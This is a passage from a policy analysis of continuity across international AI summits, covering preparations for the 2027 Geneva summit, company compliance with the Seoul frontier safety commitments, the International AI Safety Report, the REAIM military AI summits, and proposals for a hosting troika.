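The Federal Council estimates the cost of the main event at about six million francs. UVEK and EDA had planned for about five million, compared with some 43 million for the British summit and 11 million for the French one. To keep the cost down, they proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government, whose security and protocol would have added several million. They cited Seoul as a precedent, though that summit also included a leaders' session, which Yoon and Sunak chaired by video. The August announcement calls Geneva a "high-level" summit, which leaves open who will attend.

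The departments also wanted to hold the summit right before or after AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's annual conference in Geneva, and to have the conference supply much of the side programme. The Social Science Research Council's event listing, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, confirms that the two will run alongside each other. Holding both in one week saves people a second trip, but it will make the summit harder to distinguish from AI for Good, which Velasco had already counted among its competitors.

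Sponsors are to cover part of the cost. The Federal Council has promised that their money will not influence the agenda or the political results, but the departments' 2025 offer to sponsors included a place on a panel in the official programme for anyone who gave at least 250,000 francs. Whether the promise holds therefore depends on how much influence a place on a panel gives a sponsor.

A small budget may do more for continuity than a co-chair. With six million francs, Switzerland cannot easily launch a new platform for every theme, as India did, so it has good reason to use what others have built. Schneider said in New Delhi that Switzerland would try "not to reinvent the wheel" and would build on the results of all four earlier summits, which he named. He did not say which results he meant, so his promise is still only a mention on the four grades of carry-over.

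#### What is Indian and what is Swiss

Schneider also said that Switzerland fully supported India's three principles of people, progress and planet. He was speaking in front of his Indian hosts the day after the announcement, so this was partly a courtesy. The closest match in the Swiss plan is the priority on "prosperity and progress for all", which fits India's emphasis on access and development but would also fit almost any AI summit since Seoul.

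By December 2025 the two departments had collected more than 80 suggestions from federal offices and outside groups, but they waited until after the New Delhi summit to choose the priorities so that they could take its results into account. The theme they then chose was very close to what they had written before the summit. Their May 2025 draft already sought a form of global digital governance that promotes "both trust and innovation", so although the phrase is common, its Swiss origin in this case is documented.

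Rösti explained the theme in September at a conference in Bern. He said that Swiss companies and researchers were mainly responsible for innovation and the state mainly for trust, and that the state would contribute to international cooperation on questions no country can answer alone. The most important aim, he said, was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Macron and Vaishnaw had used their summits for much the same purpose.

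The summit's name also reflects its Swiss host. Officials dropped "Impact" and chose "Geneva AI Summit", which Katharina Frey of the foreign ministry linked to Swiss neutrality in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Of the earlier summits since Bletchley Park, only Seoul's had a title without a theme such as "Impact".

International law had been the most distinctive part of the original Swiss offer. The government mentioned it in June 2025 and again in February 2026, when Parmelin also urged small countries to organise so that a few powers would not control AI governance. But it is not one of the two August priorities, perhaps because legal obligations rarely attract broad consensus. In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), Schneider said that a small country cannot impose its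 ideas and that the organisers would concentrate on subjects where they saw a chance of the broadest possible consensus.

The Swiss have followed the methods of Paris and New Delhi. Their December 2025 budget provided for about five working groups, each with online sessions and one meeting in Geneva, and they hoped the groups would produce declarations or agreements before the summit. They also held an invitation-only discussion in Zurich in April 2026 and issued an open call for contributions, which together led to a report based on 55 submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). Schneider and Markus Reubi, who leads the project at the foreign ministry, helped to chair the Zurich discussion.

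#### India after its summit

India has no announced title at Geneva but is still involved. In October Parmelin promised "continuity between the two summits and beyond" and praised India for giving more weight to countries that tend to be overlooked in the technology debate. His example of how Switzerland would build on this was the International Computation and AI Network, which promotes a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, rather than one of the platforms from the New Delhi Declaration. India had treated the French projects similarly.

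The latest sign of cooperation is a roundtable at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, which the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) reported on 2 December as an official pre-summit event. Its Indian organiser was the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which had also been responsible for the roundtables with France. Participants discussed responsible data sharing, energy use in data centres and access to computing power. Energy and computing had both been New Delhi themes, so an Indian office was carrying them into the preparations for the next summit. France had done the same for New Delhi without being a co-chair, and the Bengaluru event suggests that such help is becoming regular practice.

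### Severe risks return through parliament

Global AI risks, which Paris and New Delhi played down, may return to the agenda in Geneva. Neither the Emirates nor India has publicly asked for this, but in early October members from all groups in the Swiss parliament called on the government to put these risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

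One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wants the Geneva summit to establish an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy and for banks too important to fail. He also wants standards and independent testing, because manufacturers still largely test their own models. Andrey (2026) writes in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the cross-party motion, which asks for this ambition and matching funding. Andrey is promoting his own motion, so he may be overstating the government's enthusiasm.

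In November the Swiss government opposed a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues asking it to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on the severe risks of the most capable AI. The government shares some of their concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Its opposition fits Schneider's preference for subjects on which most countries agree. In New Delhi he had argued that no single instrument could govern AI, just as no single treaty governs every machine with an engine.

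Geneva could take up severe risks even if no one passed on the earlier work. Andrey argues from Swiss models, such as the Basel rules for banks and a federal laboratory that tests for chemical and biological agents, and does not mention the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds. The Swiss could end up starting that work over, with the two governments that led it in Seoul attending as ordinary guests.

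## Company safety commitments and the scientific report: what carried them

The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds lasted less than a year, but two other products of the early summits have lasted much longer. AI companies are still revising the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and an edition of the International AI Safety Report has come out in time for every summit since Bletchley Park. France and India did not continue the ministers' plan, so somebody else must have kept the frameworks and the report going.

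### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks from its most advanced models. The deadline was "the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

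In its framework, a company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and give specific examples. It would check its models against the thresholds and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, be open about how they carried it out, and explain what part outsiders played in checking it.

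Part of this promise was unusually easy to check, because it had a deadline and anybody could look on a company's website for the document. Judging whether a company follows its own framework is much harder. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publishes the reasons. The signatories did not agree on an inspector or on a penalty for missing the deadline.

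Four more companies signed in February 2025. The table shows what all twenty had published by the end of that year. It is based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous abilities of advanced models.

| Published by the end of 2025 | Signed at Seoul | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
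| Related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

### The months before Paris

The British government kept working on the companies' safety commitments after Seoul, although it no longer had a summit to run. In September 2024, about two months after Labour took office, it announced the November conference on the frameworks (*UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*). About 100 people were invited to the conference, which was held in the San Francisco area the same week that the United States hosted the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes there.

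The call for papers in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* invited signatories to present their current or draft frameworks for criticism. It also asked what help companies without a framework would need to write one, and raised the more awkward questions of who should set the thresholds and how anyone could tell whether they were adequate. Dennis and colleagues, whose own centre helped to organise the conference, called it an additional "checkpoint" at which companies gave detailed updates. A hundred specialists meeting for two days could probably question companies more closely than the leaders at Seoul, who had an hour and a half for their whole agenda.

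Britain also kept the list of signatories. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, it added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025) spotted the change in an updated government document, but the technology ministry did not respond to its request for comment. Five days before the companies' safety frameworks were due, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised what companies, governments and researchers had learned so far about writing them.

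No government published grades when the deadline for the summit's best-known promise passed. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a small American non-profit watchdog, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly carried out every part of the promise. Six of those ten got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, relies on the tracker for its finding that six companies had complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

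The grades also give a rough idea of how many frameworks existed by the deadline. If the six companies with an F had published nothing suitable, ten of the original sixteen had published something. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. This implies that there were about five in early January, and most of the increase seems to have come in the few weeks before the Paris summit.

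In December 2025 the original signatories still had ten frameworks between them, apparently the same number as in February. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight companies without one. The deadline seems to have hurried the companies that meant to comply, but it had no effect on the others after it passed.

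### From outside trackers to laws

Non-profits have done most of the public checking of whether companies kept these commitments. One of them, METR, has an interest in the result, since it proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and its head, Beth Barnes, praised the commitments when the companies signed them. Even so, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is unflattering. It compares the 12 frameworks and finds that only nine contain thresholds based on what a model can do, and only eight set conditions for halting development. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, so the three companies without capability thresholds may still have kept that part of the promise. The four that left out conditions for halting development are harder to excuse, because all the signatories had promised to stop in the extreme case.

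Other evaluators have been harsher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the commitments too vague to easily determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the current median. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to record how far companies had put their frameworks into practice, but its top rating, "substantially implemented", was based on the companies' own answers to a survey.

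Such surveys are easy to ignore. In July 2026, four of the nine companies in the institute's wider safety index did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two of the four, xAI and Mistral, had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of public transparency. Ignoring a campaign group's questionnaire did not break their commitments, but the same questions would have been harder to ignore if they had come from the host of a summit their chief executives wanted to attend.

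In September 2025 the governor of California signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). METR quotes the law as requiring developers to "write, implement, comply with" their frameworks as well as publish them. A company covered by the law can therefore get into legal trouble for disregarding its own framework, which was not possible under the Seoul commitments.

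The EU's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that includes risk management for the most advanced models. Companies can use the code to comply with the act, which is mandatory. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), IBM and Mistral had both signed the code by December 2025, though neither had published a full Seoul framework.

These laws seem to have restarted work that had slowed after the Paris deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, according to METR's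 *Published company policies*. Such frequent revision suggests that the company is using the document, but outsiders have to keep checking which promises remain.

The laws also drew partly on the frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American state bills that passed were more modest and mirrored what companies were already doing. On the day the companies signed in Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, predicted that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. He was broadly right, although California could also have copied the policies that some companies had before Seoul.

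### What Paris and New Delhi did with the promises

Dennis and colleagues had wanted Paris to make the summits the main place for tracking the companies' progress, with regular updates for participants. Instead, the signatories of the AI Action Summit statement noted the voluntary commitments without reviewing them. Companies could report on their own progress if they wished. OpenAI, for example, used its website to list the safety reports it had published on five models since Seoul and to promise an updated framework later in the year, which it did publish.

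There was no review in New Delhi either. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs mentions voluntary industry measures in general but not the frameworks. The frameworks would rank much higher on the four grades of carry-over than the summit texts suggest, because outside groups kept publishing results.

India instead announced a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. There were two, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that the companies promised to improve understanding of how people actually use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate AI in more languages and settings. Both commitments fit India's agenda well and have little to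 do with thresholds for severe risks.

Some of the signatories were also new. In remarks quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, named several Indian companies, including Sarvam and Soket, but did not name the "leading frontier AI companies" he mentioned. No Indian company had signed at Seoul, where the Korean companies Naver and Samsung did. Hosts evidently like to see their own countries' companies among the signatories, which gives them another reason to write a new promise instead of following up an old one.

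Nolan described the New Delhi promises as "a pair of safety commitments". The description is generous for a study of how people use AI but suits the work on languages better. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite in their 2026 edition, a chatbot is more likely to do harm when people use a language that made up little of its training data, and many such languages are spoken mainly in poorer countries. Better testing in Swahili or Bengali could therefore make a model safer, but it would not settle what the company should do if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

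### A report with its own staff

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley Park, where countries agreed to an international review of the research on AI risk, as the AI Security Institute recalled in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it since.

| Edition | Published | Next summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul |
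| First full report | January 2025 | Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New Delhi, four months later |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | New Delhi, three months later |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi |

The summits set the Report's early deadlines. At Seoul, governments resolved to support future reports and expected the next one in time for Paris. By the time of the two Key Updates, however, the Report had its own schedule, and both came out months before any summit. In the foreword to the first, Bengio explained that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

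The report also has a permanent office, which the summits lack. The 2026 edition lists a secretariat of fourteen people, nine at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Thirteen of them had also worked on the November update. The change of lead writers was also more orderly than any handover a summit host has arranged. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann led the new edition on an interim basis during its planning, from February to July 2025, and stayed on as consultants when others took over.

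The front matter names no single funder, though it refers to "the governments that have supported its development". Britain probably pays a large share of the cost. The British government commissioned the Report and put the secretariat in its own institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Crown also owns the copyright, and questions go to the British technology ministry. Mila is the other visible contributor of staff.

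British support for the Report survived events that might have ended it. The Conservatives commissioned the Report, and Labour kept it. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, the same month that Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers' objections to the statement gave them no reason to stop paying civil servants to organise a scientific review. Summit diplomacy and the Report had become separate activities, although both had started at Bletchley Park.

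France and India have since widened the summit agenda, while the 2026 edition of the Report was narrowed to risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", roughly the subject that the leaders' texts have dropped. The Report leaves out subjects from the previous edition such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN scientific panel.

All six past and future hosts have nominated members of the report's advisory panel, though the list in the 2026 edition does not include the United States. Vaishnaw also wrote one of the forewords to that edition, in which he recommended "dangerous capability thresholds" and commitments to act when a model reaches them. His government's Declaration, published less than three weeks later, contains neither. Successive hosts have been happy to welcome the report, probably in part because they can admire it without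 taking on any obligation, especially as it makes no policy recommendations.

The Report now also tracks the company promises. Its 2026 edition compares the same 12 frameworks as METR and warns that no standardised outside audits check whether companies follow them. A summit secretariat could usefully do the same work, with the added power to put the results before ministers.

### What kept them going

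The Paris deadline produced a burst of published frameworks, and trackers then recorded which companies had complied. It is less clear that the trackers made any company comply, since the six that got an F in February 2025 seem to have ignored the grade. Laws had more force, but they came late and will not reach every signatory. The Report needed no new deadline or law. A respected chair gave it standing, and staff in London and Montreal kept it on time.

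These explanations are hard to separate in practice. The Report's staff worked towards summit deadlines, and the trackers could not grade anything without a written promise with a date. The evidence also comes mainly from the outputs that survived, and other summit initiatives may have failed despite having competent staff and a deadline.

But the pattern is hard to attribute to shared hosting. Britain had no formal role in Paris, yet it organised the November conference, kept the signatory list and ran the Report's secretariat. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the New Delhi one, so it was formally placed to follow the company commitments through both, but there is no public sign that it did.

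A defender of shared hosting can reply that the company commitments would not exist without it. The British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* says that "the UK and Republic of Korea have secured" them. They built on what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park and had more signatories. Britain brought its contacts from the first summit, and South Korea was well placed to recruit Naver and Samsung. Neither government would necessarily have signed up the same companies alone. This is the best argument for the Seoul arrangement, because outsiders still measure companies against the commitments.

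The elements of the Seoul commitments, however, existed before the two governments combined them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that the commitments drew on such frameworks already adopted by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain alone might have persuaded much the same American companies to sign. The deadline required only a next summit with a known host, not a co-host, and France had been announced as that host at the Bletchley Park summit.

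South Korea and Britain announced the commitments jointly, so co-hosting may have given South Korea an equal reason to follow up on them. Yet the British institute organised the conference, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a British government page recorded the new signatories. The simplest explanation is that Britain had people whose job was to follow up, in a working institute that was already testing models and talking to the companies, while South Korea had only announced at the Seoul summit that it planned to set one up.

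## The summits on military AI: the same device in another series

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began nine months before the Bletchley Park summit, and their organisers have shared the hosting from the start. The summits bring foreign and defence ministries together with companies and researchers to discuss how armed forces should use AI. Their texts are voluntary, and governments have given the series no permanent structure. But the subject has never changed, and the Netherlands and South Korea have helped to run all three summits so far, which makes REAIM a favourable test of whether shared hosting keeps a series steady.

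### Hosts and co-hosts

| Summit | Host | Co-hosts or partners | Past hosts among them | Future hosts among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands | South Korea | None, as the first summit | South Korea |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea | Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, United Kingdom | Netherlands | Kenya |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Spain | Netherlands, South Korea | Both | None known |
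| Nairobi, April 2027 | Kenya | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) named South Korea as co-host and credited it with encouraging other countries to contribute, which suggests a role that was more diplomatic than organisational. The Korea Times (2023) reported that South Korea's foreign minister said during the summit that his country would host the next one. South Korea thus had a role in the summit before its own, as India later did in Paris.

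In Seoul the Dutch stayed on as one of four co-hosts, much as the British had stayed on to co-host the AI Seoul Summit in May. Their defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke for all four at the opening, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Korean foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, chaired the ministers' roundtable. The ministry named two South Korean ministries as the organisers, so the other co-hosts may have done little of the preparation.

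Spain had co-hosted neither of the first two summits. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use* (2025), Spanish ministries and the city of A Coruña lead the organisation "in coordination with" the Dutch and Korean governments. The ministry's page for participants says that the Spanish foreign and defence ministries continued the work of the first two summits with help from the two earlier hosts. The page does not call the Netherlands and Korea co-hosts, but it gives them a more definite task than any Swiss statement has yet given the Emirates.

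Co-hosting did not establish an order of succession. Reuters reported from Seoul, in a story carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that governments were still discussing the venue and date of the third summit. The A Coruña summit also closed without a successor, and some participants expected it to be the last, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Kenya volunteered four months later. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that an envoy made the announcement on behalf of the defence minister, Soipan Tuya, who had led Kenya's delegation as a co-host in Seoul. Co-hosting had given Kenya some experience and a reason to volunteer.

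### Three texts on one subject

The first text, the REAIM (2023) Call to Action, was tentative. Governments acknowledged that they could not fully anticipate how AI would affect warfare, invited states to write national strategies, and promised to keep talking.

The Blueprint for Action followed in Seoul. It opens by "building on the Call to Action", and Cho called it a "collective answer" to the earlier text in a speech published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The full text, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), lists uses that deserve special attention, such as AI-enabled weapons and systems that advise commanders in combat. It also includes a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

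The third text, the REAIM (2026) Pathways to Action, cites both predecessors as its basis and turns many of their principles into tasks for ministries. It calls on states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It also warns that rapid advances, up to artificial superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking whether systems are reliable.

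| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans remain accountable for decisions | No transfer of responsibility to machines | Accountability of states and individuals for acts and omissions throughout a system's life |
| Training | Sufficient understanding of AI systems among their users | Ability to understand, explain and trace what a system produces | A structured training phase before operational use |
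| National policy | Strategies, frameworks and principles | The same, with standards and legislation where appropriate | A responsible official in each relevant department |
| Testing | Warning against adoption without enough of it | Rigorous testing as a subject for further talks | Testing requirements in doctrine and procurement |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control over decisions on their use | No mention |

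The first four rows show more continuity than any subject in the leaders' texts of the AI summit series. They count as "continued" on the four-grade scale of carry-over, but they miss the top grade because none of the texts records which states had written the strategies that governments called for in 2023. A ministry that had done nothing since The Hague could therefore endorse all three texts.

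A fixed subject probably explains much of this. France could drop "safety" from its summit's name, but a REAIM host could hardly drop "military" and still hold a REAIM summit. Foreign and defence ministries have also organised each meeting, so the work has stayed with departments that deal with arms and international law. The host can still choose the emphasis, though Spain's came from Seoul. Spain wanted to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. In Seoul, Cho had already asked for the principles to become concrete actions, as South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) records. India's Declaration, by contrast, did not mention the earlier texts in its own series.

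Shared hosting may also have helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the subject. Spain kept the agenda despite being new to the role, which suggests that the subject alone can keep a host to the same agenda, but the Dutch and the Koreans were working alongside it. A summit that neither of them helped to run would be a better test of whether the subject is enough.

Not every item within the subject survived. The sentence on nuclear weapons is missing from the Pathways to Action, although both governments that had led the earlier summits were partners in Coruña. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the lack of a call for a binding agreement on nuclear weapons as unsurprising. Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and all of them voted against or abstained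 on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Their reluctance explains the absence of a treaty better than it explains the loss of a non-binding sentence that the United States had accepted in 2024. The Dutch and the Koreans may have argued for the sentence and lost, or traded it for something else. The Seoul ministers' risk thresholds disappeared from the other series when no former host was among the organisers, so including one may make little difference to an item that powerful governments dislike.

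### The commission, regional meetings and the United Nations

The Dutch government also used the first summit to launch an independent body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, provides its secretariat. The commission had outsiders look for faults in its draft report in early 2025 and published the final version, *Responsible by Design* (2025), that September. The third summit was due that month but took place five months late. Five commissioners presented the report to the summit's plenary session, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), and the governments took note of it in their text.

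By RSIS's count, the Pathways to Action reflects two of the commission's five core recommendations, those on respecting ethics and international law and on national policies that keep humans responsible. It leaves out the nuclear agreement, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to the cost of sustaining new bodies.

The commission and the International AI Safety Report both started at a first summit, and each had an institute to keep the work going whoever hosted next. Unlike the report, the commission recommended policies, which gave it more influence over the wording of a summit text but also gave governments more to reject.

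Regional meetings have also connected the summits. Before the Seoul summit, the South Korean government (2024) promised to consider opinions from a series of regional consultations and workshops. Five more consultations followed in 2025. *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands held the one for Asia and the Pacific in Seoul that May, with about 40 officials from 12 countries. Spain was therefore already working with the previous hosts nine months before its own summit opened.

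The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) helped organise that meeting. Afina attended all five consultations and reported on them for the institute in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). A host's officials may move to other jobs after their summit, but UNIDIR still has the report and may still employ its author.

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). At the exchange, the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next. Just Security found that most states at the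 exchange wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many preferred a working group.

Neither government needed a formal role in the summits to sponsor a UN resolution. Working together on the summits may have made their partnership at the UN easier, but the more important cause seems to be that both governments wanted the work to continue and kept assigning people to it. RSIS (2025) proposed spreading that effort more widely through working groups to carry out the Blueprint, each under one of the five Seoul hosts and co-hosts, but the Spanish announcements a year later named only the Netherlands and South Korea as partners.

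The sponsors of the UN resolutions are also continuing the summits, which risks duplication, and Just Security warns that governments are already tired of parallel talks. The strongest reason to keep the summits separate is that they bring in companies, which may have little part in a negotiation between states.

### Fewer signatures

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
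| Endorsing states | 57 | 61 | 45 by July 2026 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The count for The Hague comes from GCSP (2023), a Swiss security policy centre, though The Korea Times gave 60. Only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña had signed when the summit closed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, another Reuters report. It says China also stayed out of the first two texts, but that is wrong about The Hague, where GCSP and RSIS both list China as a supporter. The later figure for A Coruña comes from the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

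Support therefore fell by about a quarter between Seoul and A Coruña, even counting the late endorsements. Attendance fell much less from the more than 90 states represented in Seoul, which means many governments were still willing to attend but not to sign.

All six governments that have hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit are on the Spanish list. Helping to run the series may have made them more willing to sign, but they might have signed anyway, and Britain's refusal to sign in Paris showed that a former host can reject a later summit's text. The rest of the list does not suggest that the co-hosts drew in their neighbours, since at least 28 of the 45 countries are European and only four, including Kenya, are African.

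RSIS attributes the decline partly to momentum lost through the delay, and partly to worse relations between China and the United States and between the United States and Europe. It rejects the idea that the UN track drew support away, because the same two governments were behind both. The American position went beyond any complaint about a particular host. Washington had suspended work on its own declaration about military AI, voted against the 2025 UN resolution and stayed away from the Geneva exchange. According to Just Security, it has still been less hostile to the summits than to a UN role. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, wrote that the United States and China seemed increasingly detached from REAIM, "at least for the moment".

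China's position is harder to interpret. It voted for the UN resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored and supported a new process at the UN, but would not endorse the text from the summit those two countries helped to run. It may object to the forum as much as to the subject. Russia, which the organisers have not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, objects to the forum explicitly. In Geneva it called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia has an obvious motive for this criticism, but outsiders can more easily portray the series as belonging to the Netherlands and South Korea when those two governments help to run every summit.

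Over roughly the same period, support for the main texts of the AI summit series grew from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to 90 in New Delhi, while the texts covered a wider subject and committed governments to less. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which appeared sixteen days after the A Coruña summit closed. India had no co-chair, while Spain had two experienced partners. A text's subject and obligations evidently mattered more to the United States and China than how many governments had organised the meeting.

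A long list of signatures is therefore a poor measure of continuity. RSIS suggested that a fourth summit might focus less on outcome documents and more on putting safeguards into practice. Kenya could then ask the 45 endorsers which of the measures they have adopted, a question missing from the texts of the first three summits.

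## Proposals for a troika or a small standing secretariat

Two governments that share a summit can cover only one handover, and only if both want to. The Oxford Martin memo of January 2025, by Velasco and colleagues, sets out a plan for every handover. Its thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, employees of Google DeepMind and several researchers at Chinese institutions, with the caveat that they do not necessarily agree with every recommendation. Organisers of the earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the memo.

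Velasco and colleagues compare four ways to arrange hosting: a fixed rotation, competitive bids, turns by region, and joint hosting. They see built-in continuity in joint hosting, which also spreads the costs and can pair a richer country with a poorer one. But two governments need more coordination than one, and a serious disagreement between them could halt preparations. No such deadlock became public at Seoul, where both hosts wanted much the same summit. Velasco and colleagues prefer to combine bids with turns by region, and to get continuity from a troika, a shared roadmap and a small permanent team.

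### How the proposals would work

Under their plan, governments in the region whose turn it was would bid to host, and a core group of leading AI countries would choose between them two years ahead. This would settle every succession in advance, whereas appointing an incoming co-chair settles only one. The other governments could also ask candidates what they intended to do about earlier promises while the candidates still needed their votes.

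Only members of the core group could bid. The provisional list consists of the European Union and fifteen countries, including the United States, China, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America, so those regions would have no candidate when their turn came. Velasco and colleagues favour neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to visit. Geneva is an obvious example, but Switzerland is not on the list either. The proposal includes periodic reviews of the membership criteria, so a later list could fill these gaps.

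Proposals for a troika use the word for two different arrangements. In the G20's group of past, present and next hosts, one government leaves and another joins after each summit. In the European Union, three successive presidencies write a joint agenda, and a new group of three replaces them after 18 months. The G20 version suits the AI summits better, because under the European one the last host in each group would hand over to a government from outside the group.

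A G20-style troika for Geneva would consist of India, Switzerland and the Emirates. Each government would help with the summits before and after its own, so it would be involved in three in a row, one more than a co-host. This would happen automatically, regardless of how well the governments got on.

A troika may still span too few summits to provide continuity. It can pass on knowledge, but it cannot make its members care about promises that others announced. For Paris, the troika would have been South Korea, France and India. France and India had other priorities, so South Korea would probably have had to defend the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds alone. By Geneva, no member of the troika would have led a summit that dealt with those thresholds.

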